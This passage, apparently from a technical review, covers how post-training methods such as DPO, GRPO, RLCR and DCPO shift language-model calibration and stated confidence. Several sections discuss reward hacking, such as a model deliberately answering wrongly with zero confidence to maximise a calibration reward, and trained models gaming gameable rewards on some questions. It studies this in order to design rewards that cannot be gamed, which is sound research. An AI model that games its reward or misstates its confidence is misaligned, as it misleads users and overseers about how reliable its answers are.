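An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model is almost certain of its answers and almost always wrong, and overconfidence alone is unlikely to explain that. Nakkiran and colleagues mention that some models, especially Qwen models, sometimes reasoned step by step when asked for a single word. The researchers discarded replies to mathematics problems that were too long for the single-word style. Some of the remaining replies may have contained no usable answer, and identical fragments would have counted as confident agreement.

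A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models is more informative, because it separates the stages of training. Other developers had used supervised fine-tuning on example responses to turn the base model, Mistral-7B, into one version of Zephyr, a chat model, and then applied DPO to make another. The base model and the supervised version were better calibrated than the DPO version, which had a significant calibration error. The theory predicts this pattern, because supervised fine-tuning still minimises log loss. The pattern also fits the weakness of DPO when each comparison has only one label.

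Still, this is one family of models, and DPO, unlike reinforcement learning, does not sample and score responses. The wider comparison of base and post-trained models includes many trained with reinforcement learning, but their developers changed the data, the prompt format and the objective at the same time.

### Underconfidence in base models that reason

Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics, which follows from how Nakkiran and colleagues define confidence and accuracy. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but many samples gave a different answer.

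Suppose 30 of 50 samples reach the right number and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The majority answer is correct, and its confidence is 0.6. If nearly every question looks like this, the majority answer's accuracy is close to 1, so its confidence is too low and the calibration error is about 0.4. For a user who reads only one sample, however, a confidence of 0.6 is well calibrated, because a random sample is correct 60% of the time.

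Sharpening would help on questions like these. If post-training raised the share of correct samples from 60% to 95%, it would both improve pass@1 and reduce the calibration error. Sharpening leads to overconfidence on questions where the most common answer is often wrong. Post-trained models that reasoned were still underconfident on the easy GSM8K problems but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems. One would expect this contrast if training sharpens the distribution on both kinds of problem, whether or not the most common answer is correct.

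### RLVR on a model that is already post-trained

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO without a KL penalty. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of that confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The starting model was the released Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode switched off, so it had already gone through post-training, although their tables call it "Base".

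The confidence in this experiment is a sequence probability, which Ma and colleagues define as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. The 0.88 figure can hardly be such a product, because a response of 1,000 tokens would need an average token probability of about 0.9999 to reach it.

The numbers make more sense as geometric means, which describe how predictable a typical token is. If so, the rise to 0.98 is good evidence that sampling became less varied, but much weaker evidence about the probability the model assigned to its final answer, because most of the wording can be predictable even when the answer is not.

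The calibration results are also mixed. The overconfidence error in the table counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. All rows use the sequence probability.

| Test | Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Before GRPO | 27.5 | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.750 |
| AIME 2024 | After GRPO | 42.5 | 0.370 | 0.505 | 0.736 |
| Average of five | Before GRPO | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
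| Average of five | After GRPO | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |

Ma and colleagues describe the rise from 0.312 to 0.362 as a result for AIME 2024, but in their results table these figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the AIME values are higher. ECE fell on AIME and on average, while the overconfidence error rose. Accuracy on AIME rose by 15 points and average confidence by only ten, which could explain the fall in ECE.

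The reported ECE and overconfidence error can't both follow their published definitions. The overconfidence error adds up only some of the gaps that make up ECE, so it can never be larger than ECE, but after GRPO it is 0.505 and ECE is 0.370. This could be because the software averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins. If the average confidence of 0.98 applies to AIME 2024, the reported ECE is also too low, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which would be about 0.55.

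The rise in token-level confidence is therefore the most reliable of these findings. The change in overconfidence is less certain. The slightly lower AUROC suggests only a small loss in the ability to separate right from wrong responses.

### GRPO compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on tasks that end in a single decision token, such as "B" or "Unsafe". They used the probability of that token as the measure of confidence. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation. As in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the starting models seem to be post-trained releases, although the tables call them "Base".

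The table gives accuracy followed by ECE, both in percent, for the smallest and largest models on the two tasks used in training.

| Test | Parameters | Before training | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8B | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
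| OpenAI Moderation | 8B | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |

ECE fell after GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and test set, including two test sets that were not used in training. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the fall to higher accuracy, so lower ECE alone is not good evidence that GRPO improves calibration. The figures in the table support their explanation. If nearly all the errors are in the direction of overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. For the four rows in the table, that gives 97% to 99% before GRPO and 98% to 100% after it, so confidence stayed close to 100% while accuracy rose.

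Supervised fine-tuning produced a lower ECE than GRPO in all 12 cases, but improved accuracy less. The training objective may not be the only reason for the lower ECE. The datasets contained no reasoning to imitate, so the supervised models learned to give the decision immediately, whereas the GRPO models reasoned first. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning can change calibration even in a base model.

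Yaldiz and colleagues show how much the reasoning matters. They drew 64 responses per question from the starting models at temperature 1. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of these responses, depending on the model and task. Almost no responses had moderate confidence, so GRPO could not have trained the models to prefer them.

Another experiment took a question that the model had answered with near certainty and replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different answer on another question. The decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the model was usually almost certain of the new decision too. The decision token mostly copies the conclusion of the text before it, even when that text is about a different question.

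This result limits what we can learn about GRPO from the comparison. Decision-token confidence was already close to its maximum before training, so it had almost no room to rise. Agreement among complete responses could have changed a great deal without affecting that confidence, and it would have been the better measure of what GRPO did to the answer distribution.

Yaldiz and colleagues also tried training the decision token separately. They added a log loss that pulls the decision's probability towards 1 when it is correct and pulls all the options towards equal probability when it is wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 14.8% with ordinary GRPO to 10.6%, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%. On OpenBookQA, one of the tests held out from training, ECE fell from 4.9% to 1.8% and accuracy rose slightly.

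This loss leaves some overconfidence even at its optimum. If a decision among four options is right 60% of the time, the average target for the chosen option is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7. With two options, it is 0.8. Yaldiz and colleagues accept this overconfidence because a lower target could make the final token contradict the reasoning.

### Three kinds of post-training from one starting model

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three models on problems from the same mathematics collections. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already post-trained. The first learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger teacher model. The second learned by GRPO with a 0/1 reward. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher provides target probabilities for each token.

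The confidence score measures how peaked the next-token distribution is by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. The second score is higher because the unlikely token's probability is so low. The score isn't a probability of being correct, so it can't be overconfident or underconfident. The results show only how well it ranks problems and solutions.

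The table averages results over four mathematics benchmarks. AUROC measures how reliably the score before any reasoning is higher on problems that the model goes on to solve by majority vote. For the last column, the vote includes only the 10% of completed solutions with the highest average score.

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote (%) | Vote among top 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
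| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

After reinforcement learning, the score before reasoning was worse than chance: the model's probability distribution over the first token tended to be more peaked on problems it would fail. The AUROC was 0.255 on MATH500, which has 500 problems. It was 0.18 on AMC 2023, but this is weak evidence because the model failed only about five of the 40 problems. The first token of a solution is often part of a stock opening phrase, and reinforcement learning may have changed that phrase without changing what the model could tell about the problem.

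The ranking reversed once a solution was complete. Selecting by confidence improved the vote by 5.4 points after reinforcement learning but worsened it by about five points after each of the other two methods. More than half of the improvement came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Li and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had committed to an approach. After on-policy distillation, confidence was useful early in the solution, but later on, wrong responses could have higher confidence than correct ones.

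The supervised fine-tuned model's confidence was the most useful signal for stopping bad solutions early. On AIME 2024, abandoning its low-confidence solutions to cut token use to 30% of the full budget raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. The reinforcement-learning model peaked at 25.1% with half the budget and dropped to 22.9% with 30%.

These results suggest that a model's probabilities still carry some information about correctness after reinforcement learning. A narrow distribution can still be slightly less narrow on wrong solutions, and a program that compares many solutions can use the difference. Someone who reads a single answer has nothing to compare it with, so they need the model's confidence to match how often such answers are correct.

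### Missing figures for current frontier models

Developers of the most capable models have largely stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports and model cards for nine recent models or model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks for each, but no calibration scores. They present the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The review also does not cover the newest releases.

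The GPT-4 report is the only developer's report they mention that documents how RLHF affects calibration. The claim that current frontier models are overconfident is therefore inferred from GPT-4 and from open models, most of which are much smaller. That inference is reasonable where the training methods are similar, but developers don't publish enough about their methods for outsiders to check.

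Most benchmarks already record whether each answer is correct, so developers would only have to add a confidence for each one. For models that reason at length, the probability of the final token would be a poor choice because it depends so closely on the preceding text. Agreement among repeated samples would be more informative, but taking 50 samples per question would require about 50 times as much compute as an ordinary benchmark run.

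## Confidence stated in words, and rewards that train it

Stating confidence takes only a few extra tokens, far fewer than repeated sampling, and developers can train it with a separate reward. A model that always answers "appendicitis" could then still add that it is 60% sure.

### What a correctness reward does to stated confidence

Suppose a model writes an answer and then a confidence c, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p regardless of c. The model gets the same reward for writing "60%" or "95%" after the same answer, so this reward does not train it to match its stated confidence to its accuracy.

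The stated confidence can still drift, because GRPO also applies its advantage to the tokens that express it. If correct responses state higher confidence on average, training makes high stated confidence more common.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a correctness reward to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They then measured its stated confidence by giving it the start of a sentence about its confidence and letting it fill in the number. The model got 63.0% of the questions right. Its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, which is what a model would get if it always stated 100% confidence and 37% of its answers were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

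In this case, the model's stated confidence was already unreliable before training, so there was little reliability to lose. The model was right 39.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.53, so its stated confidence averaged about 93%. Its AUROC was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Ma and colleagues found much the same with Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks. After GRPO, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372, but accuracy rose by 11 points. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, average stated confidence rose from about 90% to about 95%. AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532.

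RLHF can add a direct incentive to overstate confidence if the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording. Suppose it scores "95%" 0.5 higher than "60%" after the same answer. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of "95%" against "60%" by exp(5), or about 148. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) addresses this problem by adding stated confidence scores to the reward model's training, according to Damani and colleagues.

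Other evidence is more favourable to post-trained models. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which the stated confidence of RLHF models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which they also cite, found that slow, introspective reasoning can improve calibration. But a study by Mei and colleagues, also cited there, found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident.

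An experiment by Damani and colleagues suggests that reasoning about uncertainty helps only a little without a reward for it. They asked the model trained on correctness alone to analyse the weak points of its answer before stating a confidence. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA, and from 0.46 to 0.39 on average over six datasets outside the training data.

### Correctness minus the Brier error

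The method that Damani and colleagues propose, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), scores the answer and the stated confidence together:

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

For any answer, the best report is c = p, which earns p² on average. At p = 0.6, an honest report of 0.6 earns an average of 0.36, while a report of 1.0 earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

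Since p² grows with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct. For the patient with abdominal pain, answering appendicitis with a confidence of 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for kidney stone at 0.3 and 0.01 for bowel infection at 0.1. The optimal policy under RLCR therefore still answers "appendicitis" every time, as it did under the plain accuracy objective. It now reports its confidence of 0.6, but it still omits the other two diagnoses.

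The correctness term is necessary. Under the Brier term alone, an honest report earns −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for appendicitis. A model could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "banana", with a confidence of 0, because that forecast is perfect. Two earlier methods trained only the stated confidence in this way, and Damani and colleagues warn that larger models in particular may learn to exploit such rewards.

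The proof covers any reward of the form λz − S(c, z), where S is a proper scoring rule and λ is the value of a correct answer. It has two steps. The term λz does not depend on c, so the best report is the one that minimises the expected score, which is c = p for any proper rule. The second step asks whether the best achievable reward rises with p. Its slope is

λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0)

because a small change in c has no first-order effect at the optimum. (The last line of the published proof omits λ by mistake.) The slope must not be negative, so S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) must never exceed λ. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough.

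The log score fails the second step because its difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit. With λ = 1, an answer given with an honest confidence of 60% has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 gets 0. An honest attempt has the higher expected reward only if the best answer has at least about a 65% chance of being correct.

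Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with zero, one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of the uncertainty and a confidence. They compared RLCR with an alternative that takes more compute, in which they trained a second language model to predict whether the first one's answers were correct. The test questions had both relevant paragraphs, and the columns headed "other" show averages over the six datasets from outside the training data.

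| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other (%) | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, second model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less. Assigning 62% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's expected calibration error was about half that of the correctness-trained model, but still 0.21.

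Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the uncertainty analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

In mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy as training on the correctness reward. The second model reached the same ECE and separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. Adding a short supervised stage before RLCR, using uncertainty analyses written by a larger model, lowered ECE to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

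RLCR also makes the confidences of competing answers more consistent. If only one answer can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers across repeated samples should add up to no more than 1. With RLCR, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. They were often higher on unfamiliar datasets, though less so than for the correctness-trained model.

### Conditions for a reward that can't be gamed

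*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards encourage both honest confidence and real effort. The reward is f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. RLCR, for example, has f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². A reward can't be gamed if higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one, if an honest report is optimal, and if the expected reward for an honest report never falls as the chance of being correct rises.

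They prove that these requirements hold exactly when there is a function k(c), never negative, such that

f′(c) = (1 − c) × k(c) and g′(c) = −c × k(c)

and f is at least as large as g when c is close to 0. The reason is short. If the true chance is p, raising c changes the expected reward at the rate k(c) × (p − c), which is positive below p and negative above it, so the best report is p. The reward for an honest report changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This gap can only grow as p rises, so it is enough to check that it is not negative at the start.

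For RLCR, k(c) is 2, and f and g start at 0. If the Brier term counted twice, f would start at −1 and g would still start at 0. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct would then earn 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 on average, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

The conditions connect RLCR to the exam proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and a grader scores its reply at every threshold t, counting it as an answer when t is below c and as an abstention when t is above c. With equal weight on all thresholds, the average score is c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Weights of 2(1 − t), which emphasise low thresholds, give exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every such weighting satisfies their conditions. A stated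 confidence is also more informative than a single reply on the original exam, which showed only whether the model's confidence was above or below one threshold.

The weights determine which errors receive larger penalties. At p = 0.6, RLCR gives a penalty of 0.04 for a report that is 0.2 too high or too low. With equal weights, the penalty is 0.077 for a report of 0.8 and 0.038 for a report of 0.4, so overconfidence is penalized about twice as much. This could be useful because a real model never reaches the optimum, and developers may prefer its remaining errors to be underconfident. In experiments on question answering and mathematics, Tan and colleagues found that rewards that penalized overconfidence more tended to produce less of it. They also found that models trained on gameable rewards sometimes gamed them on selected questions.

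### How GRPO can spoil a proper score

Under a proper scoring rule, a model maximises its expected reward by reporting the probability it believes, but GRPO does not maximise exactly the expected reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that GRPO makes forecasts of random events far too extreme because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In their setting, the response is a forecast c that an event will happen, and the reward is the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. All responses in a group face the same outcome. If the event has true probability p, the average advantage that GRPO gives to a forecast is approximately

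p × (ln c − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (ln(1 − c) − μ₀)/σ₀

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if it does not. Without the two standard deviations, the formula would give the true advantage. With them, each outcome has its own weight. When forecasts gather above 0.5, rewards vary more if the event fails to happen, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁ and the penalty for overconfidence counts for less.

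The effect is easy to calculate when all the forecasts in a group are close to c. Let s be their standard deviation, and consider a forecast that is higher than the group's average by a small amount d. If the event happens, this forecast earns d/c more than average, and the standard deviation of the rewards is s/c. If the event does not happen, it earns d/(1 − c) less, and the standard deviation is s/(1 − c). After the division, the higher forecast gains d/s in the first case and loses d/s in the second. Its average advantage is

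(2p − 1) × d/s

which no longer depends on c. For p = 0.6 it is positive at 0.6, at 0.8 and at 0.95, so the forecasts keep rising to the highest value available. Without the division, the average would be d × (p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c)), which is zero at c = p. The same cancellation happens with the Brier score, so choosing a different proper score would not help. GRPO in effect replaces either score with a rule like absolute error, which is best at 0 or 1.

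Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. The model was a table of probabilities over the forecasts 0.01 to 0.99. Trained with GRPO, it learned to forecast 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, which fell to 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

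They then trained Qwen3-4B on laboratory data to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly change a pattern of gene activity in cells.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68 |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67 |

RLOO and PPO are older algorithms that also compare a response's reward with a baseline but don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four because it depends only on whether the forecast is above 0.5, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. But the ECE of 0.292 comes from late in training, after GRPO's validation score had begun to fall, and stopping earlier would probably have given a smaller error.

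The problem matters most for stated confidence when all responses in a group give the same answer. If all eight responses diagnose appendicitis, they are all right or all wrong, so their rewards differ only through their stated confidence. GRPO then pushes the stated confidence towards 100%, even with the RLCR reward. Damani and colleagues avoided this because they had removed the division by the standard deviation from their training. When a group mixes correct and wrong answers, they all share one standard deviation, and the bias is less simple.

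### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues give a different reason why methods like RLCR might fall short. In Proposition 4.2, they consider an overconfident model whose correct responses have higher average confidence than its wrong ones. They state that the gradient that raises this model's accuracy conflicts with the gradient that reduces its calibration error, so a step that improves accuracy worsens calibration, and vice versa.

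They define the calibration objective for a prompt as −ℓ(average confidence, accuracy), where the loss ℓ grows as confidence rises above accuracy. They conclude that raising the probability of correct responses makes calibration worse, because those responses are the more confident ones and so average confidence rises too.

But the same step also raises accuracy, which is the target in their definition, and the proof holds that target fixed while differentiating only the confidence. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 0.9 on correct responses and 0.8 on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 too high. In the proof's measure, the step raises accuracy at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and average confidence at a rate of 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.025. Accuracy rises ten times as fast as confidence, so the gap shrinks.

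This holds for any overconfident model if the loss is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Average confidence rises at the same rate as accuracy only if the model states a confidence of 1 on every correct response and 0 on every wrong one, and such a model is not overconfident. Including the target therefore reverses the sign of the result.

The proposition applies to a method that measures accuracy first, treats it as a constant, and then lowers confidence by making confident responses less likely. This would reduce accuracy, because confident responses are more often correct. RLCR instead compares each stated confidence with the correctness of the same response. At a stated confidence of 0.9, its Brier term is −0.01 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one, so it reinforces correctness.

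In RLCR, the correctness and Brier terms conflict when the stated confidence c is below 0.5, because the Brier term is then higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. The correctness term outweighs it, but the total reward for a correct answer is only 2c higher than for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.1, that difference is 0.2, compared with 1 from the correctness term alone, so the incentive to solve a problem is weakest where the model expects to fail. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can restore the scale, but it also gives more weight to differences in stated confidence within the group.

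### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

The method that Ma and colleagues propose, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), avoids any such conflict by giving the two parts of a response separate advantages. The reasoning and answer tokens receive an advantage based only on correctness. The confidence tokens receive one based on

−|c − target|, where target = ½ × group accuracy + ½ × z

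Group accuracy is the share of correct responses among the eight sampled for the same prompt. A model can't gain from a deliberate error, because the confidence reward isn't applied to the answer tokens. The separation is not complete, though, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the stated confidence.

The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B. In every row, the prompt asked for a stated confidence.

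| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4 | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO with combined rewards | 57.3 | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |

DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy, and this also holds for two other models. With Qwen3-14B, average accuracy was 64.5% for DCPO and 59.8% for RLCR, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 14.1% and 10.6%. The two methods' ECE differed by 0.02 or less with each model.

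The evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy compared with GRPO is weaker. Ma and colleagues highlight a drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024, but that benchmark has only 30 problems. RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five benchmarks and less accurate on the two hardest, both AIME competitions. Weak incentives at low confidence could explain this pattern. The GRPO model scored 60.4% when the prompt did not ask for a confidence, so the request alone lowered its score by three points.

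Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper score. If 60% of the responses in a group are correct, the target is 0.8 for the correct ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. A model that can't tell whether its response is correct minimises the expected absolute error by stating the median target, 0.8. At 40% accuracy, it does best by stating 0.2. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to calibrated confidence, but their theorem assumes a strictly proper score, which they don't use.

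Group accuracy also measures only how much the model's own answers vary. Suppose the model always diagnoses appendicitis in a certain kind of patient, and 60% of these patients have it. Group accuracy, which is the target for the reported confidence, is then 1 for those 60% and 0 for the rest, and the best report is 1. Group accuracy is far more informative on mathematics problems that the model solves in only some attempts.

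Using group accuracy alone as the target would make honest reports optimal on problems of this kind. But in the experiments it raised ECE to 0.209, perhaps because all responses to a question then had the same target and the model learned less about which were wrong. Using only the correctness of each response gave an ECE of 0.138 and lowered accuracy to 58.7%.

### Models that start with too few confidence values

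Even a well-designed reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model sometimes states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated confidence was mostly high even for wrong answers.

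The factor p_i that slows the growth of rare answers also slows the growth of rare confidence values. Suppose the true chance of being correct is 0.6, and the model writes "0.9" with probability 0.99 and "0.6" with probability 0.01. The expected Brier reward is 0.09 higher for "0.6", but the gradient for its logit is only about 0.0009. If the two numbers were equally likely, the gradient would be 0.0225, about 25 times as large. Most small groups of samples would also contain no "0.6".

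When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using a few high confidence values. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Ma and colleagues, however, found that RLCR raised the same model's AUROC from 0.609 to 0.753.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and replace the stated confidence in each with the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness, a target similar to DCPO's. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to write the new confidence on all the responses but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones, so it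 can associate errors with low confidence without learning to reproduce them.

Wang and colleagues prove that these targets average to the true success rate, so reporting that rate as a single number would still give the best expected proper score. Supervised training on text instead teaches the model to reproduce the spread of targets. If the target is 0.8 for 60% of the responses and 0.3 for the rest, and the model can't tell them apart, it learns to write "0.8" 60% of the time and "0.3" the rest of the time. These numbers are right only on average, so the later reinforcement learning still has to calibrate each reply. CalibSFT gives that training a wide range of numbers to start from.

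They report lower calibration error and better separation of right from wrong answers, at comparable accuracy, on 16 benchmarks with five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO. Their approach requires sampling 50 responses for every training question.

### Several answers, each with a confidence

A user who sees one answer and its confidence learns how doubtful that answer is, but not which other answers might be correct. Puri and colleagues therefore train a model to write K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier error of the K confidences. A simpler version leaves out the confidences and rewards only the number of correct answers.

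With K = 3, a list of appendicitis, kidney stone and bowel infection always includes the patient's correct diagnosis. Confidences of 60%, 30% and 10% give an expected reward of 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, while confidences of 100%, 0% and 0% give 0.73. The optimal reply therefore contains the whole distribution in its text, not in the model's token probabilities, which may still be concentrated on writing this same list every time.

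The main test used DDXPlus, a dataset of simulated patients for whom several diagnoses may be plausible. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases to list three diagnoses. They compared each list with three separate samples from a model they had trained to give one diagnosis. Coverage in the table is the average number of correct diagnoses per set. It must count repeated diagnoses only once, because otherwise three samples that are each right half the time would average 1.5.

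| Training | Answers per response | Coverage | First answer correct | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Correctness only | 3 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| With confidences | 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1,378 |
| With confidences | 3 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |

Training for three answers raised coverage and roughly halved the cost, but the first answer was correct less often. This may be partly because the reward ignores the order of the answers, so nothing trains the model to put the most likely diagnosis first. Asking for a list may also lower first-answer accuracy by itself. When the single-answer model trained only for correctness was prompted to list three diagnoses, its first answer was also correct only 42% of the time, and its coverage was 0.67.

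The loss did not appear in every task. On MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, the first program was correct 29% of the time after training for one answer and 49% after correctness-only training for three. The number of distinct correct programs per set rose from 0.98 to 1.35.

The confidence reward improved calibration on DDXPlus. For models trained to list three diagnoses, the ECE of the first answer was 0.16 without the reward and 0.01 with it. A single-answer model trained with RLCR did about as well, at 0.02.

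Calibration was worse on HotpotQA with one or both relevant paragraphs missing. The first answer's ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer RLCR model. Fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 1. Instead, they tended to add up to 1, as they had before reinforcement learning.

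## What is lost when the model is sampled many times

A user can get several answers from a model by asking for a list in one reply, or by sampling it repeatedly and keeping whichever answer passes a check. With repeated sampling, success depends on pass@k. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, and this happens in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### How two models can change places

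On a single problem, the model with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@k, because pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with pass@1 (p). Averaged over several problems, the model with the higher pass@1 can have the lower pass@k. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) compares two models on two problems, each with one correct answer. The first model gives probability 1 to the right answer on one problem and probability 1 to a wrong answer on the other. The second gives probability 0.1 to the right answer and 0.9 to a wrong answer on each problem.

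| Samples per problem | First model (%) | Second model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 6 | 50 | 47 |
| 7 | 50 | 52 |
| 20 | 50 | 88 |
| 50 | 50 | 99 |

The second model has a higher pass@k from seven samples onward, but it isn't better calibrated. Its most likely answer has a confidence of 0.9 and is wrong on both problems, whereas the first model is right half the time with a confidence of 1. A high pass@k requires only that the correct answer keep some probability. Researchers also call pass@k coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts.

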